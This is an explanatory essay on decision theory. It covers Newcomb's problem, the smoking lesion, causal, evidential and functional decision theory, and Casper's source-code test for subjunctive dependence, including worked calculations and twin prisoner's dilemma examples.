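# Subjunctive dependence and the source-code test: when another agent's behaviour counts as depending on your choice

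## Newcomb's problem and the question of which correlations count

In decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals, subjunctive dependence is a link between an agent's choice and certain events that the choice does not cause. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) introduced the term. Such events include an accurate prediction, made yesterday, of what the agent will choose, and the choice of an exact copy of the agent in another room. Decision theorists already had two ways of handling these events. An agent can hold them fixed, since nothing it does now will change them, or it can treat its own choice as evidence about them. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted only some of these events to count as depending on the choice. Such a theory is only as good as its way of distinguishing the events that count from those that don't, and the argument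 about how to do this goes back to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

### Two boxes and a predictor

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice. The predictor put the $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The predictor has since left, and the agent knows all of this.

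| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, counting only what the act causes. The agent's choice cannot put money into box B or take it out, so the probability *q* that the box is full is the same for both choices. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × *q*, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of *q*, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the argument with a friend who can see into box B and signals which choice would leave the agent richer. She signals "both" whether the box is full or empty, so the agent can know her advice without seeing the signal.

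Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had done. Here every correlation counts, whatever its origin. An EDT agent asks how likely box B is to be full given that it one-boxes, and how likely given that it two-boxes, and weights the payoffs accordingly:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

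An EDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000 behind. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the EDT agent's one-boxing. That is a slip: the correct figure is $990,000, which they do print when they run the same probabilities for a different agent.)

The predictor does not need to be nearly this accurate. Suppose it is right with probability *p* for both one-boxers and two-boxers. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × (1 − *p*) + $1,000 × *p*, or $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *p*. One-boxing is worth more when *p* is above 50.05%. A predictor barely better than a coin flip is enough because the prize in box B is a thousand times the sure money in box A. So if all correlations count, one-boxing is the better choice whenever one-boxers are more than a tenth of a percentage point likelier than two-boxers to find the box full. Very weak correlations can meet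 this condition, so it matters a great deal whether a given correlation should count.

Nozick tried the problem on friends and students. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes him as saying that the answer seemed obvious to almost everyone, but that they split almost evenly, with many "thinking that the opposing half is just being silly." After Martin Gardner described the problem in his *Scientific American* column in 1973, the readers who wrote in favoured one-boxing by 5 to 2. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% took both boxes and 31.2% took one.

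One-boxers mostly argue from the results. They tend to get $1,000,000, while two-boxers tend to get $1,000, and money is the only goal in the problem. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. On their view, the two-boxer who got $1,000 faced an empty box and could not have got the million, while the one-boxer who got $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000. Neither side seems able to persuade the other with this example alone, which is why a second example has played such a large part in the debate.

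### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms, an agent is deciding whether to smoke. In her imaginary world, smoking is correlated with lung cancer because a lesion causes both, and smoking itself does not cause cancer. People with the lesion love to smoke, and 99% of them develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth the equivalent of $1,000 to her, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000.

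Suppose for simplicity that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. If we treat the problem like Newcomb's, refraining corresponds to one-boxing and escaping cancer corresponds to a full box. If the agent refrains, she has a 99% chance of escaping cancer, so refraining is worth $990,000. If she smokes, she has a 1% chance of escaping it, so smoking is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. These are the same sums as before, and by this reasoning she should refrain.

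Most people reject this answer. Refraining doesn't change whether she has the lesion, so she gives up something she enjoys without lowering her risk of cancer. All she gains is the absence of a bad sign. David Lewis called reasoning aimed at avoiding bad signs "managing the news". In a 2021 post, *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, Schwarz observes that intuitions about Newcomb's original problem are notoriously divided, whereas almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to advise the agent against smoking.

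Defenders of EDT respond to this example with what philosophers call the tickle defence. The lesion presumably gets people to smoke by giving them a craving, and people can usually notice their cravings. Once an agent has noticed hers, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion. For her, smoking is no longer correlated with cancer, so EDT lets her smoke. Schwarz is not persuaded that a rational person must know her own desires this well, which seems fair. Yudkowsky and Soares concede more than he does. They argue that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion for an EDT agent to worry about. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers drop it.

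So the smoking lesion is weaker evidence against EDT than its fame suggests. It is still an example of a correlation that an agent could believe in and that nearly everyone thinks she should ignore. The tickle defence also doesn't help anyone who wants to one-box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion, because the same reasoning applies to both. An EDT agent that knows the beliefs and desires that will settle its choice learns nothing more about the prediction from the choice itself, so it takes both boxes.

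Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent to one-box and smoke, since that combination does best across the two problems. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that no rational agent can consistently do both. In each problem, a background process that the act does not affect determines whether the agent gets the equivalent of $1,000,000, and the agent then decides whether to take a sure $1,000. An agent who treats the act as evidence about the background process should one-box and refrain from smoking, while an agent who doesn't should two-box and smoke. The payoffs are the same in both problems and the probabilities can be too, so the arithmetic cannot justify treating the problems differently.

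Yudkowsky replied to this in 2010 using only causal reasoning. Suppose a CDT agent is offered two binding commitments, one to one-box, which takes effect before the predictor makes its prediction, and one not to smoke, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. She will accept the first, because making it causes the predictor to expect one-boxing and fill the box. She will decline the second, because not smoking does nothing to the lesion. So even by CDT's own standards, the two problems must differ in a way that matters to a choice. This seems right, but it doesn't show that one-boxing is rational for someone who is already facing the boxes and made no commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that a causal decision theorist can agree that it is wise to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand and still hold that two-boxing is the rational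 act when the choice comes.

If the correlation between choice and prediction should guide an agent, but the correlation between smoking and cancer should not, what distinguishes them? Causation can't be the difference, because the choice doesn't cause the prediction and, in this example, smoking doesn't cause cancer.

### Intervening on a variable

CDT uses interventions, a tool from the study of causation, to decide which correlations count, and functional decision theory later borrows the same tool. An intervention sets one variable in a model by hand and lets only the variables downstream of it change. This differs from observing the variable. Seeing a barometer fall is a reason to expect rain, because falling air pressure both moves the needle and brings the rain, but pushing the needle down by hand gives no reason to expect rain.

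An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* puts numbers on the difference. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency, which makes her likely to eat a banana and also likely to get a migraine. She cannot feel the deficiency and notices no craving (so the tickle defence has nothing to work with). The causal diagram has three variables and two arrows:

banana ← potassium deficiency → migraine

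Neither eating a banana nor having a migraine directly causes the other. Cheryl has the deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of a migraine. On other days both chances are 10%. She values eating a banana at 1 unit and having a migraine at -20.

If Cheryl merely observes that she is eating a banana, she should think a deficiency likely and put her chance of a migraine at about 65%. If she observes that she is not eating one, the chance is about 12%. A simple version of EDT uses these figures, which make eating the banana worth about −12 and not eating it about −2.4, so it recommends not eating it. Treating the banana as an intervention means erasing the arrow from the deficiency to the banana and setting "banana" to yes or no by hand. The chance of a deficiency then stays at its usual 20%, and the chance of a migraine is 26% either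 way. Eating the banana is now worth −4.2 and not eating it −5.2, and the one-unit difference is the pleasure of the banana.

In this form of CDT, an agent treats its own act as an intervention. If Cheryl's variables are relabelled "lesion", "smoking" and "cancer", a smoker who follows the procedure smokes, as most people think she should. But Newcomb's problem has the same causal structure. The agent's disposition before the game causes both its choice and the prediction, and no arrow runs from the choice to the prediction. Once the arrow into the choice is erased, the probability that the box is full is the same for every option the agent considers, so the agent two-boxes.

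Yudkowsky and Soares object that this erases too much. If a CDT agent two-boxes, finds box B empty, and is asked what it would have got by one-boxing, it will answer "nothing". That answer describes a world in which a highly accurate predictor was wrong on just this occasion. They argue that EDT takes too many correlations into account and CDT too few.

### Functional decision theory

Their alternative, functional decision theory (FDT), keeps the idea of an intervention but applies it one step before the bodily act, to the output of the agent's decision function. A decision function is the mapping from an agent's information to its choice, whatever physical system or program computes it. Under FDT, an agent should choose as if it were setting that function's output wherever anything computes the function, and consider what else would change as a result.

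In Newcomb's problem, two arrows lead from the output of the agent's decision function, one to the agent's act and one to the prediction. The arrow to the prediction is there because the predictor built an accurate model of how the agent decides. When the agent imagines its function returning "one box", the prediction changes to match, the values are again $990,000 and $11,000, and the agent one-boxes. In the smoking lesion problem, an arrow leads from the output to the act of smoking, but none leads to the cancer. The chance of cancer is therefore the same whether the agent imagines its function returning "smoke" or "don't smoke", and the agent smokes. FDT thus recommends both one-boxing and smoking, a combination that Gibbard and Harper had ruled out.

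FDT delivers these verdicts, however, because of where Yudkowsky and Soares drew the arrows. If they had added an arrow from the decision function to the cancer, the same procedure would give the opposite advice about smoking. They leave that arrow out because a predictor models the agent and reasons about what it will do, whereas a lesion does neither. This reason is convincing for these two cases, but it is less helpful for a predictor that relies on, say, the agent's nationality or a list of its past choices, and such a predictor could easily be more than 50.05% accurate. Researchers have established methods for inferring causal diagrams from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no comparable method exists for the arrows FDT needs, and they call finding one perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory.

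They call the relation these arrows are meant to represent "subjunctive dependence" and define it by whether two systems compute the same function. In January 2020, Stephen Casper proposed testing instead whether the correlation would still hold if the agent had different source code.

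## Two definitions: computing the same function, and surviving a change of source code

### Computing the same function

Yudkowsky and Soares explain subjunctive dependence with a pair of calculators. Suppose two working calculators are both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too, although neither machine affects the other. The inference could fail if a cosmic ray struck a circuit or the observer imagined the number. But if neither calculator has made an error, their answers must agree. This holds even if the calculators differ in design, because both compute the same sum.

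The definition, called the same-function definition here, generalises from this example. When two physical systems "are computing the same function", their behaviours "subjunctively depend" on that function. A function is a fixed assignment of outputs to inputs, such as addition, which assigns 7336 to the pair 6288 and 1048. An agent's decision function is a far more complicated example. If an agent and a model of that agent both compute it, their outputs agree for the same reason the calculators' outputs do.

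The link between two calculators that agree need not be causal. Shared history could explain the agreement between any two calculators on Earth, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two on different sides of the universe would also agree, even if humans made one and aliens who discovered arithmetic independently made the other. Two species could likewise arrive separately at the same theory of rational choice. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what kind of thing a mathematical function is.

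They treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something different if the calculator had displayed something different. If that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated. This does not count as subjunctive dependence, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

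These last two examples rely on something that isn't in the definition. The scribe only copies a number, so it is a stretch to say that she and the calculator compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares include her because of what she *would* have written, and they exclude the pink calculators for a similar reason. They seem to be using two criteria: whether two things compute the same function, and whether one would vary with the other. Their wording allows both, since it gives a sufficient condition for dependence without saying that the condition is necessary. But an FDT agent also needs to know what doesn't depend on its output, because when it imagines a different output, it has to imagine changes in "all and only" the things that subjunctively depend on that output.

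Even the predictor in Newcomb's problem fits the definition a little awkwardly. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that she is not literally implementing the agent's decision function, but argue that she has an accurate mental representation of it, so that the agent has a kind of twin inside her mind. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) instead treats the agent's decision function as an input to the predictor's own function, which explains how their outputs can be correlated even though they compute different functions. Both descriptions work for a predictor who knows how the agent decides, but they don't help much with one who knows only a few facts about the agent.

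Yudkowsky and Soares credit several predecessors with similar ideas, including the philosophers David Gauthier, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn, and the computer scientists Gary Drescher and Wei Dai. Dai's updateless decision theory of 2009 is probably the closest. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, an agent following this theory does what it would have committed to doing before observing anything about the world.

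### Supposing the impossible

The comparison with arithmetic creates a problem because a decision function that returns "one box" for a certain input does so necessarily, just as 6288 and 1048 necessarily add up to 7336. An FDT agent compares what would happen if its function returned "one box" with what would happen if it returned "two boxes", but one of these suppositions is logically impossible. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. Nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason with counterpossibles, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

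Schwarz, who refereed a version of their paper for a philosophy journal, argued the point in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. Mathematicians often suppose something false in order to refute it, and they accept whatever follows. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Suppose an agent's function in fact returns "one box". By the mathematicians' standard, if it had returned "two boxes", box B would have been empty and would also have contained a million dollars. An agent can't use that standard to compare its options.

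Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They argue that people reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false, and that an FDT agent only has to work out how a particular predictor's prediction would differ. The argument has some merit, because an agent that is still deliberating doesn't know which output is the impossible one. But they don't supply a method for working this out, so their view rests on the hope that one exists.

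Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant, FDT′, that seems to require a less extreme supposition. Its followers imagine using a different decision function instead of imagining that their actual function has a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this variant because the predictor has modelled the agent's actual function. To keep the prediction in line with the act, the agent must also imagine every predictor of that function predicting as if the function behaved like its substitute, which brings the impossible supposition back. Schwarz proposes that the agent simply suppose it is the kind of agent who one-boxes. Such agents could exist, so this is an ordinary supposition about a contingent fact. About a year later, Casper arrived at a similar definition, apparently for different reasons.

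### Casper's definition

Casper published his definition on 5 January 2020, in a blog post that defends FDT against the charge that it assumes backwards causation. He bases the defence on two principles. The first is that decision theory is about "what type of source code you should be running", and not about what to choose with some unpredictable free will. An agent's source code is the particular program it runs. In Newcomb's problem the agent is predictable by assumption, so Casper thinks it misleading to picture the agent in front of the boxes, free to go either way. It will do whatever its program makes it do. And because the program existed before the prediction, it can influence the prediction by ordinary causation:

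act ← source code → prediction

This has the same structure as the diagram of Cheryl's banana and her migraine, with the source code replacing the potassium deficiency. CDT intervenes on the act, whereas Casper intervenes on the common cause. He thinks FDT is just CDT used to choose which program to enter the game with, and he wishes its inventors had named it "meta-causal".

Yudkowsky and Soares had already distanced themselves from this formulation. In their paper, an FDT agent asks what would happen if her current decision process reached a different conclusion, not what would happen if she used a different process. Casper's question suits someone who can choose a program, such as a designer, while theirs suits an agent whose program is already running. The two questions often have the same answer, which may be why they are easy to confuse.

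Casper's second principle defines subjunctive dependence. A predictor P depends on an agent A "to the extent that P makes predictions of A's actions based on correlations", provided that these correlations "cannot be confounded by my choice of what source code A runs". Casper uses "confounded" to mean something like "spoiled", which may mislead readers who know some statistics, where a confounder is a hidden common cause that produces a correlation. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for an AI alignment newsletter later that month, put this more clearly as "correlations that aren't destroyed by changing the source code". Shah liked the idea but called it an imperfect criterion, since FDT should also apply to humans, who don't control their source code.

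To pass this test, the match between act and prediction must survive the change of code, not the prediction itself. Suppose a designer replaces a one-boxing program with a two-boxing one. If the act and prediction still match, the prediction must have changed too. If the prediction stayed the same, they no longer match, and the two were merely correlated.

Casper wanted a new definition because he thinks the old one works well for a predictor who has the agent's source code and runs it, but poorly for almost any other. The philosopher William MacAskill had objected to FDT that a predictor can be accurate without running anything equivalent to the agent's decision process, and defenders of FDT had replied that such a predictor is using mere correlations. Casper thinks this reply overlooks a predictor who watches the agent, perhaps in earlier Newcomb games, infers something about its program,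 and so predicts its choices better than chance without knowing which function it computes. He wants that prediction to count as dependent on the agent, and he believes the same-function definition excludes it.

Casper's definition also runs in one direction, from an agent to its predictor, whereas the older one applies to any two systems that share a function, even if neither predicts the other. The phrase "to the extent that" also makes dependence a matter of degree in Casper's definition. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an error-prone predictor weakens the interdependence, but their definition offers no way to measure the weakening, because two systems either compute the same function or they don't.

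### The test as a procedure

Casper doesn't explain how to measure the extent of a dependence either. The procedure below is a reconstruction, which uses interventions to put a number on it:

1. Draw a causal model that includes the agent's source code, its act, the prediction, and whatever information the predictor uses.
2. Set the source code by hand to a program that one-boxes. Leave everything upstream of the code as it was, and work out the probability that box B is full. Call this *q*₁.
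3. Do the same with a program that two-boxes, and call the result *q*₂.
4. Subtract.

The difference is the shift in prediction, δ:

δ = *q*₁ − *q*₂

The value of δ measures how much changing the program changes the probability of a given prediction. At 0 the prediction doesn't follow the code at all, and at 1 it follows the code perfectly.

It takes one more step to find out when one-boxing code pays. An agent with the one-boxing program expects $1,000,000 × *q*₁. An agent with the two-boxing program expects $1,000,000 × *q*₂ + $1,000. The one-boxing program does better when

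$1,000,000 × (*q*₁ − *q*₂) > $1,000, which means δ > 0.001.

The threshold is the ratio of the sure prize to the uncertain one. If box A held $100,000, δ would have to exceed 0.1.

If the predictor is right with probability *p* whichever program the agent runs, then *q*₁ is *p* and *q*₂ is 1 − *p*, so δ is 2*p* − 1. With *p* at 99%, δ is 0.98, and the one-boxing program is worth $980,000 − $1,000 = $979,000 more than the two-boxing program, the same as the gap between the two acts under EDT. δ reaches the threshold of 0.001 at an accuracy of 50.05%, as before.

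The test therefore agrees with EDT in Newcomb's problem, but disagrees with it in the smoking lesion problem. Suppose that half the population has the lesion and that, as before, everyone with it smokes and nobody else does. Smokers have a 1% chance of escaping cancer and abstainers have a 99% chance, so the observed difference is 0.98, the same as in Newcomb's problem. Giving an agent a program that smokes doesn't give her the lesion, so her chance of escaping cancer is 50%. It is also 50% with a program that refrains, so δ is zero.

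| How we get the difference in the chance of the $1,000,000 prize | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| By observing the act (EDT) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| By setting the act (CDT) | 0 | 0 |
| By setting the source code (δ) | 0.98 | 0 |

The two problems differ only in the last row. An agent who decides by δ will one-box and smoke, as Yudkowsky and Soares wanted. No step of the calculation requires supposing anything impossible. The procedure needs a causal model that includes the source code, and a mistaken model will produce a mistaken δ. But its arrows are ordinary causal arrows, which researchers know how to investigate.

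*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) formalises a similar procedure. Its models have one layer of ordinary variables, such as the decision and the prediction, and a second layer for the mechanisms that determine them. The mechanism for a decision is a variable called the decision rule, and setting it is much like setting the source code.

The reconstruction also shows that a predictor's overall accuracy can be of little use to an agent. Imagine a predictor who announces "one box" for everybody, in a town where 99% of people one-box. She is right 99% of the time, but box B is full whichever program the agent runs, so δ is zero and the two-boxing program earns $1,000 more. In general, δ is *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1, where *p*₁ is the predictor's accuracy with one-boxing programs and *p*₂ is her accuracy with two-boxing programs. Here that is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. In a puzzle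 of MacAskill's, the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Casper similarly complains that we can't tell what this figure implies for the agent in the puzzle without knowing which agents it covers.

### Which programs to compare

Shah's wording, "changing the source code", needs to be restricted to changes that alter what the agent chooses. Most changes to a program make no difference to what it does. If a programmer renames the variables or translates the whole program into another language, an agent that one-boxed will still one-box, and a good predictor will predict one-boxing both times. Someone who compared these two programs would see the same prediction and might wrongly conclude that it didn't depend on the agent.

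That isn't quite enough either, because a predictor might care about how an agent decides. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a rule that always picks the option that comes first alphabetically, and a predictor who rewards agents that follow this rule and punishes all others. If she runs a Newcomb game with the options "one box" and "two boxes", she fills box B for an agent running the alphabetical program, which picks "one box", and leaves it empty for an agent running CDT, which two-boxes. So δ is 1 when we compare these two programs. But she also leaves the box empty for an agent that one-boxes after careful calculation, so δ is zero when we compare that agent's program with the CDT program.

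So δ measures dependence on the agent's *choice* only if it is about the same for every pairing of a one-boxing program with a two-boxing program. If δ varies between pairings, the predictor is responding to something else in the code. Yudkowsky and Soares think it unfair to judge a decision theory by such problems, though they think it fair to reward agents for their predicted acts. Casper's first principle doesn't exclude these problems. A designer who knew about the alphabetical predictor would rightly install the alphabetical program.

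### What the wording leaves open

Casper's definition doesn't specify when the source code changes. Suppose the predictor examines the agent's code on Monday and the agent faces the boxes on Tuesday. If a designer swaps the program on Sunday (an early change), the predictor examines the new program and δ is 0.98, which supports one-boxing. If the designer swaps it on Monday night (a late change), the predictor has already made its prediction and δ is zero, which supports two-boxing.

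Casper almost certainly has an early change in mind. He describes an agent that enters an environment with whatever code its designer gave it, and when he works through MacAskill's puzzle, he assumes that the agent receives an unaltered version of the program the predictor studied. But causal decision theorists don't object to an early change. Schwarz thinks it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent, and grants that in some environments the answer could be FDT. He denies that this makes the rule's advice correct for an agent already facing the boxes. We can use Casper's test to work out which predictions a designer can influence, but to derive advice for the agent we also need his first principle, which a causal decision theorist will reject.

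The definition also doesn't specify which other systems change along with the agent. This hardly matters in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor reads the new code and so the change affects its prediction by ordinary causation. But it matters a great deal for Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples. If we reprogram the calculator in Paris so that it no longer carries digits, it will display 7226 for 6288 + 1048. The scribe will write 7226, so her note passes the test. But another calculator working on the same sum will still display 7336. The correlation has not survived the change of code, so by Casper's test, taken literally, neither calculator depends on the other. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares used this same pair to explain subjunctive dependence. To get their answer, we would have to reprogram both calculators at once, and Casper's definition contains no rule for when a change to one system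 should also be made to another.

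## An exact copy: the prisoner's dilemma against a twin

The question of which other systems change along with the agent matters most when one of them is an exact copy of her. The standard example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with an agent who plays against her "psychological twin". Both twins know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. They choose in separate rooms and cannot communicate. The table shows what the agent wins.

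| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Apart from the labels, this is the table for Newcomb's problem. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. The condition for cooperating is therefore the same. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are now the probabilities that the twin cooperates when the agent runs a cooperating program and a defecting one, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when δ is above 0.001. If the twin always does what the agent does, δ is 1, and the agent earns $1,000,000 with the cooperating program and $1,000 with the defecting one.

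The threshold is this low only because of the payoffs. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a prisoner called Twinky and her clone, who each get one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose the clone matches Twinky's choice with probability *p*, whichever choice she makes. Twinky then serves an average of 10 − 9*p* years if she stays silent and 5*p* years if she confesses, so silence is better only when *p* is above about 71%. A 60% chance of a match would justify cooperating for a million dollars, but it is too low to justify silence with these prison terms.

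### One course of reasoning in two rooms

A CDT agent reasons that her choice won't affect her twin's, and that defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so both defect and get $1,000 each. An FDT agent recognises that she and her twin are following the same reasoning, and asks what it should conclude. If it favours cooperation, both get $1,000,000, and if it favours defection, both get $1,000, so she cooperates. An EDT agent also cooperates, because her cooperation is evidence that her twin will cooperate too.

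Schwarz agrees that people who stay silent in this situation do better than people who confess, but still thinks that Twinky should confess. He adds that designers who want cooperative agents don't need FDT, because they can build agents who care about each other. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, suppose an agent valued her twin's money as much as her own. If her twin cooperated, their combined payoff would be $2,000,000 if she cooperated and $1,001,000 if she defected. If her twin defected, it would be $1,001,000 if she cooperated and $2,000 if she defected. She would therefore cooperate on purely causal grounds, so the success of cooperative twins is weak evidence that one twin's choice depends on the other's.

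Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that the twin's choice depends on the agent's. The agent controls her algorithm, since she is free to cooperate or defect. Her twin runs the same algorithm, so the agent controls the twin's algorithm too, and the correlation between their choices "is not spurious".

They illustrate a spurious correlation with a blackmailer who can predict the agent accurately and knows whether her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. The blackmailer sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying is excellent evidence that the house has no termites, so under EDT she should pay. But if her algorithm returned "pay" instead of "don't pay", this would only change when she got a letter, not how likely her house was to have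 termites. In the prisoner's dilemma, a different output would change her twin's choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the distinction between types and tokens to address whether the agent controls the same algorithm that her twin runs. A word is a type, and its separate appearances on a page are tokens. A CDT agent intervenes on a token, her own act, while an FDT agent intervenes on the type, of which both twins' choices are instances. If an agent can control the type, she controls her twin's choice too. But a causal decision theorist will say that she controls only her own token, so Levinstein and Soares's argument assumes the point in dispute.

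There is a better argument against CDT in a case that doesn't involve a twin. Death tells an agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. Yesterday he predicted whether she would be in Damascus or Aleppo, and he will go to the city he predicted. He predicts her choices perfectly, but he cannot predict a truly random coin. She can buy such a coin for $1 and use it to decide where to go. She values her life at $1,000. Without the coin she is certain to die, and with it she has an even chance of surviving. CDT holds Death's location fixed, so going to at least one of the cities always has an expected value of $500 or more, while buying the coin has an expected value of $499. CDT therefore recommends not buying it. This is hard to accept, and it suggests that CDT is missing some real link between her choice and Death's. It doesn't show that the link is the one FDT proposes, since EDT also recommends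 buying the coin.

### Changing the code before and after copying

*Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory*, the post that contains Casper's definition, lists twin prisoner's dilemmas among the problems in which FDT recommends cooperating. Whether his test supports this depends on when the agent's code is changed. Suppose a programmer writes the code on Sunday, a copier duplicates it on Monday, and the two copies play on Tuesday. If the code is changed on Sunday, the copier duplicates the new version and the twins still match, but if only the agent's code is changed on Monday night, the twin still runs the old version.

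| | Agent gets cooperating code | Agent gets defecting code | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early change | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 1 |
| Late change, twin's code cooperates | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | 0 |
| Late change, twin's code defects | $0 | $1,000 | 0 |

An early change supports cooperation even if the copier is unreliable. If the copier reverses the twin's decision in a fraction *e* of cases, δ is 1 − 2*e*, which stays above 0.001 until *e* reaches 49.95%. A late change always favours defection by $1,000, and the last two rows of the table are the CDT agent's reasoning. So the standard example of subjunctive dependence easily meets Casper's definition if the change is read as early, but doesn't meet it at all if the change is read as late.

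*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes a similar ambiguity in what it means to intervene on a twin's policy. The intervention might change only what the agent's own copy of the code compiles into (the program her machine runs) and leave her twin's policy unchanged. The paper assigns this model to CDT. The intervention might instead change how the code compiles in all cases, which changes the twin's policy too. The paper calls this second model "logical-causal" and assigns it to FDT. In the twin dilemma, unlike in Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on which model is used.

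Another option is to make the change early, by replacing the source code itself, which in the physical model is an ordinary common cause of both twins' policies. This gives the same result as the logical model without requiring us to imagine the same code compiling into something it doesn't.

### Which copies change together

Even when the designer changes the code "early", the test can treat the twins differently. Suppose the agent is the copy and her twin is the original. The agent has no source code until the copier creates her on Monday. If a designer gives her different code at that moment, the original doesn't change, so δ is zero. If the agent is instead the original, a designer can change her code on Sunday, before the copy is made, so δ is 1. Taken literally, the test implies that the original should cooperate and the copy should defect, although they face identical payoffs and may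 not know which of them is which.

The obvious repair is to make the change at the point where the two programs' histories meet. Both twins then get a δ of 1, and the rule relies only on ordinary causation. But this fails for twins with no shared history, such as identical programs that distant civilisations happened to write independently, because no single change of code reaches both. We could instead require that changing one system means changing every system that computes the same function. This would cover the distant civilisations, but it repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, so Casper's test would no longer be an alternative to it.

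A common cause also explains the match in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which considers an AI agent about to play against an exact copy of itself. The agent is uncertain about the causes that shaped both its own policy and the copy's, so its beliefs about the two are correlated, and learning about its own policy tells it something about the copy. It should therefore expect the copy to match it, without anyone changing any code. But EDT already uses correlated beliefs alone, and they don't settle whether the correlation should count in a choice.

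Schwarz uses an example to argue that an agent can do worse by reasoning as if its choice changed every instance of a function. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. So FDT tells him to have children, and he ends up much worse off than a CDT agent in his position.

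One reader objected that the story is inconsistent if every generation chooses exactly alike, because some ancestor must have had children without this reason. Schwarz answered that he meant only that the father probably chose as the son does. His example still seems to work. Defenders of FDT could say that the son is right to have children, given how much he values existing, but he must then reason as if his own birth were still undecided, which is uncomfortable.

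### Supposing that a fixed function returns something else

FDT avoids the questions about dates and copying. An FDT agent keeps both twins' code as it is and imagines their shared function returning "defect". But if the function actually returns "cooperate", she is imagining something logically impossible. Levinstein and Soares admit there is no full theory of such suppositions. They only insist that in any satisfactory theory, all instances of a function change together.

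Schwarz doubts that a satisfactory theory is possible. Besides objecting that anything follows from an impossibility, he argues that the agent's probabilities would stop making sense. When she supposes that her function returns "defect", she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, since she could hardly compare sums of money if she were unsure whether 0 equals 1. But basic arithmetic entails that her function returns "cooperate". In ordinary probability theory, whatever follows from a certainty is also certain, so she would have to be certain that it returns "defect" and also that it returns "cooperate". MacAskill mentions the same problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that they can borrow a theorem of the philosopher James Joyce, which derives a rule for maximising expected utility from conditions on an agent's preferences. The problem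 undermines this claim because the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by comparing an agent's imagined scenarios to notes on scratch paper, which are tools for making a decision and don't express beliefs. An agent can use such notes without believing that they are accurate. But she still needs to get a number from them for each option, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how she should do this when the imagined scenario is impossible.

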